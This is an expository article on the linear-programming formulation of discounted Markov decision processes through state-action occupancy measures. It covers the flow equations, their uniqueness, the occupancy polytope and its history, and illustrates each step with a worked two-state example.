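# Linear programming over state-action occupancy measures for Markov decision processes

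## Background: Markov decision processes and linear programs

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated decisions. At regular moments, a decision maker observes the state of a system and chooses an action, which earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, gives the example of selling a house. One offer arrives each week, and the seller accepts or rejects it. Rejected offers never come back, and each week without a sale costs money in upkeep. The seller needs a rule for when to accept. Bäuerle and Rieder (2010), in *Markov Decision Processes*, trace the theory to Richard Bellman and Lloyd Shapley in the 1950s and list applications from computer science to biology.

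Linear programming is the optimisation of a linear function subject to linear constraints. George Dantzig developed its best-known algorithm, the simplex method, in 1947. Around 1960, several researchers found that a Markov decision process can be written as a linear program if the unknowns are the frequencies with which each action occurs in each state, instead of the rule for choosing actions that produces them.

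### The process and its policies

A finite Markov decision process has finitely many states and, in each state s, finitely many actions. Taking action a in state s gives the reward r(s,a) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The process is called Markov because the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The start distribution μ gives the probability of starting in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t. A reward of 1 at every step therefore has the discounted total 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ = 1/2.

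It often helps to treat a discounted process as one that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. The discounted total is then the ordinary expected total up to the end. Kallenberg's 1983 model, which allows the process to break down and stop, includes discounting in this way by multiplying every transition probability by γ.

A policy is the decision maker's complete plan. The most general kind is history-dependent, meaning that each choice may depend on every earlier state and action, and may be random. For example, a history-dependent policy can stay on the first visit to a state and leave on the second. Puterman and Chan (2022) point out in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* that the storage such policies need grows exponentially with the length of the problem, which makes them hard even to write down. A stationary policy looks only at the current state and applies the same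 action probabilities at every step. A deterministic policy is a stationary policy with no randomness, so it lists one action per state.

In *Derman's book as inspiration*, Kallenberg (2013) states the standard result that, for both discounted and long-run average reward, some deterministic policy does at least as well as every other policy, including history-dependent ones. This makes the problem finite, but in practice there are far too many deterministic policies to enumerate. The numbers of actions multiply across states, so 20 states with 10 actions each allow 10²⁰ deterministic policies.

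### The value function and a two-state example

The value function of a policy gives, for each state s, the expected discounted reward from starting in s and following the policy. The optimal value function V gives the best that any policy can achieve from each state. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ], with the sum running over next states s′.

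Whatever the decision maker does now, the best continuation from the next state s′ is worth V(s′), which is multiplied by γ because it comes one step later. The best action now therefore maximises immediate reward plus discounted continuation value. The equation has exactly one solution. If two functions differ by at most d in every state, applying the right-hand side to both gives functions that differ by at most γd. Applying it to a solution leaves the solution unchanged, so any two solutions must be equal. A policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal.

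We use one small example throughout. The process has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions in each state, stay and move. Move leads to the other state, and all transitions are deterministic. Staying earns a reward of 1 in state 1 and 3 in state 2, and moving earns 0 from either state. The discount factor is 1/2 and the start distribution is (1/2, 1/2).

The Bellman equation for this process is a pair of equations:

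V(1) = max( 1 + V(1)/2, V(2)/2 )

V(2) = max( 3 + V(2)/2, V(1)/2 )

If staying is best in state 2, then V(2) = 3 + V(2)/2, so V(2) = 6. If moving is best in state 1, then V(1) = 6/2 = 3. Both assumptions are correct, because staying in state 1 for one more step would give 1 + 3/2 = 2.5, which is less than 3, and leaving state 2 would give 3/2, which is less than 6. So V = (3, 6), and the optimal policy is to move in state 1 and stay in state 2. In state 1, the decision maker gives up a reward of 1 now to collect 3 per step later.

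Repeated substitution converges to the same answer without guessing. Starting from (0, 0) and feeding each result back into the right-hand side gives (1, 3), (1.5, 4.5), (2.25, 5.25) and so on. The largest error halves each time, from 6 to 3, 1.5 and 0.75, as expected with γ = 1/2. In state 1, staying looks better in the first round, the two actions tie in the second, and moving is better from the third round on.

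There are only four deterministic policies, so we can also compare them all. The return in the last column is the value averaged over the start distribution, here (V(1) + V(2))/2.

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value from 1 | Value from 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| move | stay | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| stay | move | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| move | move | 0 | 0 | 0 |

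In discounted Markov decision processes, the optimal policy does at least as well as any other policy from every starting state, not just on average across states.

### Linear programs

A linear program is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function of several variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Here is a small one, unrelated to the two-state process:

maximise 3y + 2z subject to y + z ≤ 4, y ≤ 3, z ≤ 3, y ≥ 0, z ≥ 0.

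For example, a workshop makes y batches of tables at a profit of 3 per batch and z batches of chairs at a profit of 2 per batch. Each batch takes one of the four available days, and the workshop has timber for three batches of tables and fabric for three batches of chairs.

The feasible set, which consists of all points that satisfy the constraints, is here a pentagon with corners (0,0), (3,0), (3,1), (1,3) and (0,3). A polyhedron is a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and a polytope is a bounded polyhedron. Kallenberg's 1983 book follows this usage, but Van Roy and Mason's *Formulation and Analysis of Linear Programs* (2016) also applies "polytope" to unbounded sets.

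A vertex, or corner, is a feasible point that does not lie between two other feasible points. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its vertices, so the value of a linear function at that point is the same weighted average of its values at the vertices. No point can therefore have a higher value than the best vertex. In the workshop example, the profits at the five vertices are 0, 9, 11, 9 and 6, so the maximum profit is 11, at (3,1).

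A basic feasible solution is a feasible point at which as many independent constraints hold with equality as there are variables. The point (3,1) is one, because there are two variables and the limits on days and timber both hold with equality there. Van Roy and Mason prove that basic feasible solutions and vertices are the same points, so algorithms can use this definition to recognise a vertex by algebra.

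The idea is more useful when the constraints are equations in nonnegative variables. Adding a variable for each unused resource turns the workshop's three limits into y + z + (unused days) = 4, y + (unused timber) = 3 and z + (unused fabric) = 3. The vertex (3, 1) becomes (3, 1, 0, 0, 2), which has three positive entries for three equations. In general, a vertex has at most as many positive entries as there are equations. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* use this fact to match vertices with deterministic policies.

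Checking every vertex is as impractical as checking every policy. Van Roy and Mason calculate that a linear program with 20 variables and 100 constraints has more than 5 × 10^20 ways to choose which 20 constraints hold with equality. The simplex method avoids checking every vertex by moving from one basic feasible solution to another that is at least as good.

Every linear program also has a partner, its dual, which comes from looking for upper bounds. Multiply the limit on days by 3 and the result is 3y + 3z ≤ 12. Since z is not negative, profit can never exceed 12. Twice the limit on days plus once the limit on timber does better, because it adds up to 3y + 2z ≤ 11. The dual is the search for the best bound of this kind. Its unknowns are multipliers w₁, w₂ and w₃ for days, timber and fabric:

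minimise 4w₁ + 3w₂ + 3w₃ subject to w₁ + w₂ ≥ 3, w₁ + w₃ ≥ 2, and all three nonnegative.

Weak duality means that every feasible set of multipliers gives an upper bound on the profit of every feasible plan, as with the bounds 12 and 11 here. Strong duality is the much less obvious theorem that if the original program, called the primal, has an optimal solution, the best bound equals the best value. In the workshop example both are 11, and the multipliers (2, 1, 0) give that bound. Because the two values match, checking the multipliers is enough to verify that (3,1) is the best plan.

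Complementary slackness relates the primal and dual optimal solutions. A slack constraint has a multiplier of zero. For example, the workshop uses fabric for one batch out of three, so w₃ = 0. If a variable is positive, its dual constraint holds with equality. Since y = 3 and z = 1 are both positive, their dual constraints hold as 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 0 = 2. Van Roy and Mason interpret the multipliers as prices. In their example of a factory that makes cars and trucks, one more percent of metal-stamping capacity would raise monthly profit by about $0.681 million, and one more percent of engine assembly capacity would raise it by about $0.092 million. Extra capacity on the car and truck assembly lines, which are already partly idle, would not raise profit.

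### Why frequencies make the problem linear

The return of a stationary policy can be maximised directly over its action probabilities, but it is not in general a concave function of them. In the two-state process, let p be the probability that the policy moves out of state 1. If the policy always moves out of state 2, the return is 3(1 − p)/(2 + p). This is 1.5 at p = 0 and 0 at p = 1, but 0.6 at p = 1/2, which is below the average of the endpoint values, 0.75. If the policy always stays in state 2, the return is (4 + 5p)/(1 + p). This is 4 at p = 0 and 4.5 at p = 1, but about 4.33 at p = 1/2, which is above the average of 4.25. The return is therefore neither concave nor convex in the policy. Concavity would guarantee that a policy no small change can improve is the best overall, so that general guarantee does not apply here.

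The return is curved in p because a stationary policy uses the same probability p on every visit to state 1. The chance of never having left state 1 after t steps is therefore (1 − p)^t, and the return sums these powers over all t.

A policy's occupancy measure x(s,a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a, scaled so that the shares sum to 1. The discounted reward is the sum of r(s,a) x(s,a), up to the constant factor 1 − γ. In the order (state 1 stay, state 1 move, state 2 stay, state 2 move), the policy "stay in 1, move in 2" has the vector (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) and the policy that always moves has (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). The first policy earns 3/4 and the second earns 0. The average of the two vectors is (3/8, 1/4, 0, 3/8), which gives a reward of 3/8, halfway between the two policies' rewards.

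We can achieve that average by tossing one fair coin before the process starts to choose which policy to follow throughout. The expected return is then 0.75, whereas tossing a new coin on every visit to state 1 gives the 0.6 found above. Averaging frequencies is different from averaging action probabilities, and the expected return is linear only in the frequencies.

The achievable vectors x are exactly the nonnegative solutions of the flow equations, which consist of one linear equation per state. Since the objective is also linear, the whole problem is a linear program. Kallenberg's 1983 book lists practical benefits of this formulation. Industrial users could run the linear programming codes they already had and could study how the optimal policy changes as the data change. Linear programming was also the only technique Kallenberg then knew for handling additional constraints on the policy.

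### Origins around 1960

The change of variables appears in Manne (1959), *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, which treats inventory control over an infinite horizon. Its unknowns x_ij are the joint probabilities of being in state i and making decision j. The journal version, Manne (1960), *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, offered the method as a possible alternative to Bellman's equation for numerical work, and noted that the close tie between two traditionally separate fields was interesting regardless of its computational usefulness. A short note in the same journal issue, *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, used the properties of linear programs to prove that an optimal solution without randomisation exists. Wolfe and Dantzig (1959), in *Linear Programming in a Markov Chain*, reached the same conclusion by showing that a suitable solution cannot have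 more positive entries than there are states with positive probability, which leaves one choice for each such state.

Manne's program and the one De Ghellinck published in 1960 were both for the long-run average reward per step. D'Epenoux contributed the program for discounted reward in a 1960 French paper on production and storage. The English version, *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem* (d'Epenoux, 1963), presents the work as combining dynamic and linear programming to handle time discounting. Kallenberg divides the credit this way in the 2013 article, and Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre name the same three pioneers in *The Linear Programming Approach*. Kallenberg adds that De Ghellinck's and Manne's formulations were for the irreducible case, in which every deterministic policy keeps returning to every state; the discounted formulation does not require this condition.

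Cyrus Derman then made the frequencies themselves the main object of study. Derman (1962) showed, for several control problems with finitely many states and decisions, that the optimal rules belong to a restricted class and that linear programs find them. Derman's 1970 book, *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*, has a chapter on state-action frequencies and problems with constraints, which Kallenberg regards as the starting point for the study of constrained processes. Derman also noted in the book that, for average reward, nobody had yet published a satisfactory account of the frequency program for processes that can settle into several separate groups of states. Arie Hordijk and Kallenberg supplied one in 1979.

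## The discounted occupancy measure and its flow equations

Fix a policy and a start distribution. At each time t there is some probability P(s_t = s, a_t = a) that the process is in state s and the decision maker takes action a. The occupancy measure adds up these probabilities over time, with weight γ^t on time t:

x(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a), with t running from 0 to infinity.

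The definition uses only the probability of each state-action pair at each time, so it applies to every policy, including history-dependent ones. At each time the probabilities of all the pairs sum to 1, and the weights γ^t sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ makes x a probability distribution over state-action pairs.

In the two-state process, we write a deterministic policy as (action in state 1, action in state 2). Under (move, stay), half the runs start in state 1, move at time 0 and stay in state 2 from then on. The other half stay in state 2 throughout. Time 0 has weight 1/2, so x(1, move) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The remaining weight, 3/4, is on staying in state 2, so the vector is (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0). The opposite policy, (stay, move), has the vector (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) given earlier.

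Many authors leave out the factor 1 − γ. An entry is then the expected discounted number of visits to a pair, and the entries sum to 1/(1 − γ), as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves by summing over pairs before summing over time. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, use this version, and so do Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. The two versions carry the same information, but their formulas differ:

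| | Normalised (used here) | Unnormalised |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of an entry | discounted share of time | expected discounted number of visits |
| Sum of the entries | 1 | 1/(1 − γ) |
| Expected discounted reward | r·x/(1 − γ) | r·x |
| Start term in the flow equations | (1 − γ)μ(s) | μ(s) |
| Vector of (move, stay) | (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0) | (0, 1/2, 3/2, 0) |

### The pair at a random stopping time

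As before, treat discounting as a chance of 1 − γ that the process ends after each step, and let T be the time of the last step. For T to equal t, the process must continue t times and then end, which has probability (1 − γ)γ^t. This is the geometric distribution. Averaging P(s_t = s, a_t = a) over it gives exactly the definition of x, so

x(s,a) = P(s_T = s, a_T = a).

The occupancy of a pair is the probability that it is the last pair before the process ends. Under (move, stay), the last pair is (1, move) only if the run starts in state 1 and ends after the first pair, which again gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) describe this in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* as marginalising out time, that is, averaging over the moment of observation. *Non-Convex Global Optimization as an Optimal Stabilization Problem* (2025) shows that an exponentially distributed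 moment plays the same role in continuous time.

We can also sample from x this way, by simulating the policy, ending the run with probability 1 − γ after each step, and recording the last state-action pair. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) include the factor 1 − γ in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* so that they can sample from the result.

The average of T is γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 1/2 and 99 for γ = 0.99. When γ is close to 1, the process usually ends late and its starting point matters less. The lecture slides *Linear Programming* (Cevher, 2025) illustrate this with maps of occupancy on a grid for discount factors from 0.7 to 0.99. In the two-state process, the policy (move, stay) has x(1, move) = (1 − γ)/2, which falls from 0.25 at γ = 1/2 to 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

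### The return as a weighted sum

The expected discounted reward depends on the policy only through x. At time t the expected reward is the sum of r(s,a) P(s_t = s, a_t = a) over all pairs, so:

E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]
= Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) P(s_t = s, a_t = a)
= Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)
= Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) x(s,a) / (1 − γ)
= r·x / (1 − γ).

The third line swaps the two sums, which is valid because a finite process has bounded rewards, so the discounted series converges absolutely. The quantity r·x is the normalised return, which equals the expected reward at the random time T.

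With r = (1, 0, 3, 0), the policy (move, stay) has normalised return 3 × 3/4 = 2.25. Dividing by 1 − γ = 1/2 gives 4.5, the value in the earlier table of deterministic policies. The policy (stay, move) has normalised return 0.75, and the same division gives 1.5.

The vector x does not depend on the rewards, so computing it once is enough to evaluate a policy under any reward function. If each move now has reward −1, r becomes (1, −1, 3, −1). With the same x, the normalised return of (move, stay) becomes 2.25 − 0.25 = 2.

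### The flow equations

Not every probability distribution over pairs is the occupancy measure of some policy. In the example, no policy can put all its occupancy on staying in state 1, because half of the runs start in state 2. The flow equations express this kind of restriction. To derive them, start with the state occupancy of a state s′, which is d(s′) = Σ_a x(s′,a), and separate time 0 from the later times:

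d(s′) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥1} γ^t P(s_t = s′).

To be in s′ at a time t ≥ 1, the process must have been in some state s at time t − 1, with some action a, and then have moved from s to s′. By the Markov property,

P(s_t = s′) = Σ_{s,a} P(s_{t−1} = s, a_{t−1} = a) P(s′|s,a).

Substitute this into the first equation, take one factor γ out of γ^t, and count time from t − 1 instead of t. For each pair (s,a), the remaining sum over time is

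(1 − γ) Σ_{t≥1} γ^{t−1} P(s_{t−1} = s, a_{t−1} = a),

which is x(s,a) by definition. The result is one equation for each state s′:

Σ_a x(s′,a) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) x(s,a).

The left side is the occupancy leaving s′, through all its actions. The right side is the start mass of s′ plus the discounted occupancy entering it. The derivation puts no condition on how the policy chooses its actions, so the equations hold for history-dependent policies too. In the example they are:

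x(1, stay) + x(1, move) = 1/4 + ½ [ x(1, stay) + x(2, move) ]

x(2, stay) + x(2, move) = 1/4 + ½ [ x(1, move) + x(2, stay) ]

The vector (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0) satisfies both equations, since 1/4 = 1/4 + 0 and 3/4 = 1/4 + ½ (1/4 + 3/4). With four unknowns, the two equations have many other solutions, and the next section proves that each nonnegative one is the occupancy measure of some policy.

Adding up the flow equations over all states gives total = (1 − γ) + γ × total, so the entries of every solution sum to 1. A common mistake is to mix the normalised and unnormalised versions. The notes *Linear programming formulation* define x with the factor 1 − γ but write the flow equations with the full start distribution, so the solutions sum to 1/(1 − γ) instead. Belomestny and colleagues at one point require a vector that sums to 1 and also satisfies the unnormalised equations. No such vector exists,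 because adding up those equations would give 1 − γ = 1.

### One policy, one solution

Now fix a stationary policy π, and let π(a|s) be its probability of taking action a in state s. The choice of action depends only on the current state, so x(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s), and it is enough to find d. Let P_π be the matrix whose entry P_π(s′|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) P(s′|s,a) is the probability of going from s to s′ in one step under π. The flow equations become

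d = (1 − γ)μ + γ P_π^T d,

where the superscript T marks the transpose, the matrix with rows and columns exchanged. This equation has exactly one solution whenever γ is below 1. Suppose that two vectors solve it and let y be their difference. The start term cancels, which leaves y = γ P_π^T y. Taking absolute values and adding over states gives

Σ_{s′} |y(s′)| ≤ γ Σ_{s′} Σ_s P_π(s′|s) |y(s)| = γ Σ_s |y(s)|.

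The last step holds because the probabilities of leaving s for the various next states sum to 1. A nonnegative number that is no larger than γ times itself must be 0, so y = 0 and the two solutions are equal. The same argument shows that the square matrix I − γP_π^T, where I is the identity matrix, maps only the zero vector to zero. It is therefore invertible, and d = (1 − γ)(I − γP_π^T)⁻¹ μ.

There are several other proofs. Belomestny and colleagues track the largest entry of a vector instead of the sum and show that I − γP_π is invertible, which is equivalent because a matrix is invertible exactly when its transpose is. Syed and colleagues use diagonal dominance. In each column of I − γP_π^T, the diagonal entry is 1 − γP_π(s|s), and the absolute values of the other entries sum to γ − γP_π(s|s). The diagonal entry is larger by 1 − γ in every column, so the matrix is invertible. (Their matrix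 has a row and column for each state-action pair, but the calculation is the same.) For continuous states, *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that the right-hand side of the equation shrinks distances between distributions by the factor γ.

All these arguments use only the facts that γ is below 1 and that transition probabilities sum to 1. Uniqueness therefore does not require ergodicity, the condition that the process can get from every state to every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. It also does not require any weaker form of connectedness between states, or a unique stationary distribution for the policy. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, assume unique stationary distributions only for γ = 1, and note that discounting makes the assumption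 unnecessary.

Under the policy (stay, stay), the example splits into two states with no transitions between them. Without discounting, every distribution over the two states is stationary. With γ = 1/2, the equation is d = μ/2 + d/2, and its only solution is d = μ = (1/2, 1/2). At γ = 1, the start term disappears and the inequality in the proof holds for every y, so the long-run average reward case needs a further condition.

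### Occupancy and the stationary distribution

A stationary distribution describes the long run and satisfies d = P_π^T d, with no start term and no discount. Under (stay, move), every run ends up in state 1 and stays there, so the stationary distribution is (1, 0). The state occupancy is (3/4, 1/4), because half of the runs start in state 2 and are there only at time 0, which carries half of the total weight.

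A policy's discounted state occupancy can also be close to its stationary distribution. In a machine-replacement problem that starts with a good machine, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the optimal policy's state occupancy as (0.6897, 0.3103) and its stationary distribution as (0.6667, 0.3333). The occupancy puts slightly more weight on the starting state because of discounting.

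The terminology is also confusing. Müller and Montúfar call occupancy measures "discounted stationary" distributions, while Belomestny and colleagues use "state-action visitation distribution" for the undiscounted stationary one. The first name is accurate if it refers to a modified process that, at each step, restarts from μ with probability 1 − γ and otherwise follows P_π. The modified process's stationary distribution satisfies d = (1 − γ)μ + γP_π^T d, so it is the state occupancy of the original process, even if the original process does not have a unique stationary distribution.

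### Linear in the occupancy, nonlinear in the policy

Averaging occupancy measures averages returns, as in the earlier coin toss between two policies that differed only in state 1. The same holds for the policies (move, stay) and (stay, move), which differ in both states and have normalised returns 2.25 and 0.75. The average of their occupancy measures is (3/8, 1/8, 3/8, 1/8), and its return is 3/8 + 9/8 = 1.5, the average of 2.25 and 0.75.

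Averaging their action probabilities instead gives the policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 at every step, in both states. Its occupancy measure is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), and its return is 1/4 + 3/4 = 1. The returns differ because a policy determines both the action shares within each state and, through P_π, how much time the process spends in each state.

The whole path between the two policies is worth computing. Let the decision maker use the action of (move, stay) with probability λ at each step, and that of (stay, move) otherwise. The next state is then state 2 with probability λ, whatever the current state, so d(2) = 1/4 + λ/2 and d(1) = 3/4 − λ/2. The normalised return is

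(1 − λ) d(1) + 3λ d(2) = 3/4 − λ/2 + 2λ².

This is 0.75 at λ = 0 and 2.25 at λ = 1, but it dips to about 0.72 at λ = 1/8. A small step from the worse policy towards the better one therefore lowers the return.

Müller and Montúfar describe how the occupancies and the return depend on the policy in general. Solving for d by Cramer's rule, which expresses the solution of a linear system as a ratio of determinants, gives both as ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities. Along the line between two policies that differ in k states, these polynomials have degree at most k. If the policies differ in only one state, the occupancy measure moves along a straight segment, though at an uneven speed. For instance, moving out of state 1 with probability 1/2 and always moving out of state 2 gives (3/10, 3/10, 0, 2/5), which lies three fifths of the way from the vector of (stay, move) to that of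 (move, move), although the policy is halfway between the two. If the policies differ in two states, the path can leave the segment, which is how the return above could dip.

Milosevic and Scherf call the map from a neural network policy's parameters to its occupancy measure x highly non-convex. The return is still linear in x, but an algorithm that adjusts the parameters does not benefit from that linearity.

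### Order and spread

The occupancy measure summarizes the distribution over whole trajectories, the infinite sequences of states and actions that a run can produce. Very different trajectory distributions can have the same x. For example, tossing one fair coin before the start and following either (move, stay) or (stay, move) for the whole run gives (3/8, 1/8, 3/8, 1/8). Syed and colleagues call this a mixed policy and show that every mixed policy has the same occupancy as some stationary policy. Here the stationary policy stays with probability 3/4 in both states. Its state occupancy is (1/2, 1/2), so in each state staying has occupancy 3/8 and moving has 1/8.

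No run moves more than once under the mixed policy, whereas a run under the stationary policy keeps moving back and forth forever. Both policies have the same x, so a rule such as "move at most once" cannot be expressed as a condition on x. Nor does x show exactly when visits occur, because it sums discounted visits over time. With γ = 1/2, one visit at time 0 counts as much as visits at every later time combined.

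The average return is the same under both policies, but the spread between runs is not. To separate the runs, Wiltzer and colleagues define a random occupancy measure, which records the discounted share of time in each state for a single run, and whose expected value is the usual occupancy. Applied to state-action pairs, it gives four equally likely outcomes for the mixed policy:

| Start state | Policy drawn | Occupancy of the run | Discounted reward |
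|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (move, stay) | (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | (move, stay) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 6 |
| 1 | (stay, move) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (stay, move) | (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) | 1 |

The mean reward is 3 and the variance is 3.5. The stationary policy has the same mean but a variance of 3, so x alone is not enough to assess risk. Wiltzer and colleagues illustrate the same loss of information with a T-shaped maze, in which a policy turns back at the fork with probability 1/6, goes right with probability 1/2 and goes left with probability 1/3. The ordinary occupancy measure averages these three behaviours, while the distribution of the random occupancy measure keeps them separate. When rewards are deterministic, that distribution determines the full distribution of returns for any reward function.

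## Why the achievable frequencies form a polytope

For a finite process with start distribution μ and discount factor γ below 1, every policy's occupancy measure satisfies the flow equations. The theorem in this section states that, conversely, every nonnegative solution of those equations is the occupancy measure of some policy.

1. The occupancy measure of every policy, including every history-dependent one, is nonnegative and satisfies the flow equations.
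2. Every nonnegative x that satisfies the flow equations is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy π(a|s) = x(s,a)/d(s), where d(s) = Σ_a x(s,a). In states with d(s) = 0, π may use any action probabilities.

The achievable frequencies are therefore exactly the points of the occupancy polytope. Müller and Montúfar credit the polytope result to Derman's 1970 book. The theorem appears in the form above in the University of Washington's *Homework 3*, where students prove it in three steps.

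### The proof

Part 1 follows mostly from the earlier derivation of the flow equations, which holds for every policy. Any policy, together with a start distribution, fixes a probability distribution over trajectories, as in RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, so the probabilities P(s_t = s, a_t = a) exist. The occupancy x(s,a) is a sum of these probabilities with positive weights, so it cannot be negative.

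For part 2, let x be a nonnegative solution and define π as in the theorem. Then x(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s) for every pair. Where d(s) > 0, this is just the definition of π. Where d(s) = 0, the entries x(s,a) are nonnegative numbers that add up to 0, so they are all 0 and both sides agree whatever π does. Substituting d(s) π(a|s) for x(s,a) in the flow equations gives

d(s′) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ_s P_π(s′|s) d(s).

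The state occupancy of π satisfies the same equation, and the equation has only one solution when γ is below 1. So d is the state occupancy of π, and x(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s) is the occupancy measure of π.

The choice of actions in states with d(s) = 0 does not matter, because the process never reaches them. The flow equation for such a state has 0 on the left and only nonnegative terms on the right, so every term on the right is 0. Therefore, no run starts in the state, and no state-action pair with positive occupancy leads to it.

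Nonnegativity is essential in part 2. In the two-state process, the vector (1, −1/2, 1, −1/2) satisfies both flow equations and sums to 1, but no policy achieves it because frequencies cannot be negative.

The set is bounded because its points have nonnegative entries that sum to 1, and it is nonempty because every policy gives a point in it. For γ < 1, adding up the flow equations shows that the entries sum to 1. At γ = 1, adding them up shows only that the total equals itself, so the requirement that the entries sum to 1 must be added as a separate equation.

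### Stationary policies are enough

The two parts together show that history-dependent policies achieve no frequencies beyond those that stationary policies achieve. By part 1, the occupancy measure x of any history-dependent policy is a nonnegative solution of the flow equations, and by part 2, some stationary policy has the same x.

In state s, the stationary policy chooses action a with probability x(s,a)/d(s). Since x(s,a) is the probability that (s,a) is the last pair before the process ends, this ratio is the probability that the last action is a, given that the last state is s. The stationary policy averages what the original policy does in state s, weighting early visits more than late ones.

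For example, let the decision maker in the two-state process stay at time 0 and move at every later step. Time 0 has weight 1/2, and half of the runs start in each state, so staying has occupancy 1/4 in each state. At every later time half of the runs are still in each state, so moving also has occupancy 1/4 in each. The occupancy measure is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The stationary policy that stays or moves with probability 1/2 each at every step has the same occupancy measure, and both policies have a return of 2.

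The return is a weighted sum of the occupancies, so the two policies have the same return for every reward function. According to *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018), Borkar proved the equivalence for countably many states in 1988, and later authors extended it to more general spaces. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes write in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (2023) that textbooks had reported the countable case for decades.

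The trajectories still differ. A run stays exactly once under "stay once, then move" and any number of times under the coin-tossing policy.

The two policies have equal occupancies only for the start distribution used to compute x. From state 1, "stay once, then move" earns 1 and the coin-tossing policy earns 1.5. From state 2, they earn 3 and 2.5. Half of the runs start in each state, so both policies average 2. If every run started in state 1, the occupancy measure of "stay once, then move" would be (1/2, 1/3, 0, 1/6), and the matching stationary policy would stay in state 1 with probability 3/5 and always move out of state 2. This dependence on the start distribution doesn't affect the search for the best policy, since some deterministic policy is best from every start.

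### The polytope of the two-state process

The example has four variables and two equations, which leaves two free variables. Write u for x(1, move) and v for x(2, move). Solving the flow equations for the other two entries gives

x(1, stay) = 1/2 − 2u + v

x(2, stay) = 1/2 − 2v + u

All four entries must be nonnegative, so the polytope is the part of the plane where u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0, 2u − v ≤ 1/2 and 2v − u ≤ 1/2. This is a kite, symmetric about the line u = v. Its four corners are the occupancy measures of the four deterministic policies:

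| Policy | (u, v) | Occupancy measure | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| (stay, stay) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) | 2 |
| (move, stay) | (1/4, 0) | (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0) | 2.25 |
| (stay, move) | (0, 1/4) | (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) | 0.75 |
| (move, move) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) | 0 |

A corner is a feasible point where two of the four inequalities hold with equality, and there are six ways to choose two entries to set to zero. Four of them leave one action in each state and give the corners in the table. The other two set both entries of one state to zero, which is infeasible because the start distribution alone contributes 1/4 to each state. For state 1, this would require u = 0 and 1/2 + v = 0, so v = −1/2.

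In these coordinates the normalised return x(1, stay) + 3x(2, stay) equals 2 + u − 5v. It rises with u and falls with v, and its maximum over the kite is at (1/4, 0), the corner of (move, stay).

### Splitting a randomised policy

To prove that the corners always come from deterministic policies, we can split a randomised policy into simpler ones. Let π be a stationary policy that randomises in state s, and suppose d(s) > 0. For each action a that π may take in s, let π_a be the policy that always takes a in s and is otherwise the same as π. Let x_a be the occupancy measure of π_a and d_a its state occupancy. Splitting π at s means writing x, the occupancy measure of π, as a weighted average of the vectors x_a.

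Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, show that for discounted processes this is always possible, and that the only weights that work are

w(a) = x(s,a) / d_a(s).

Altman had earlier given a more complicated formula. The simpler one follows from part 2 of the theorem. Let z be the weighted average of the vectors x_a, with weights w(a) that are proportional to π(a|s)/d_a(s) and add up to 1. Whether a run ever reaches s does not depend on what the policy would do there, so d_a(s) is positive. An average of nonnegative solutions is a nonnegative solution, so z is the occupancy measure of the policy obtained by dividing z by its state totals. In every state other than s, each x_a divides its occupancy among the actions in the same proportions as π, so z does too. In s, the entry z(s,a) is w(a) d_a(s), which is proportional to π(a|s). The policy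 obtained from z is therefore π, and z = x. Comparing the entries for (s,a) gives the formula.

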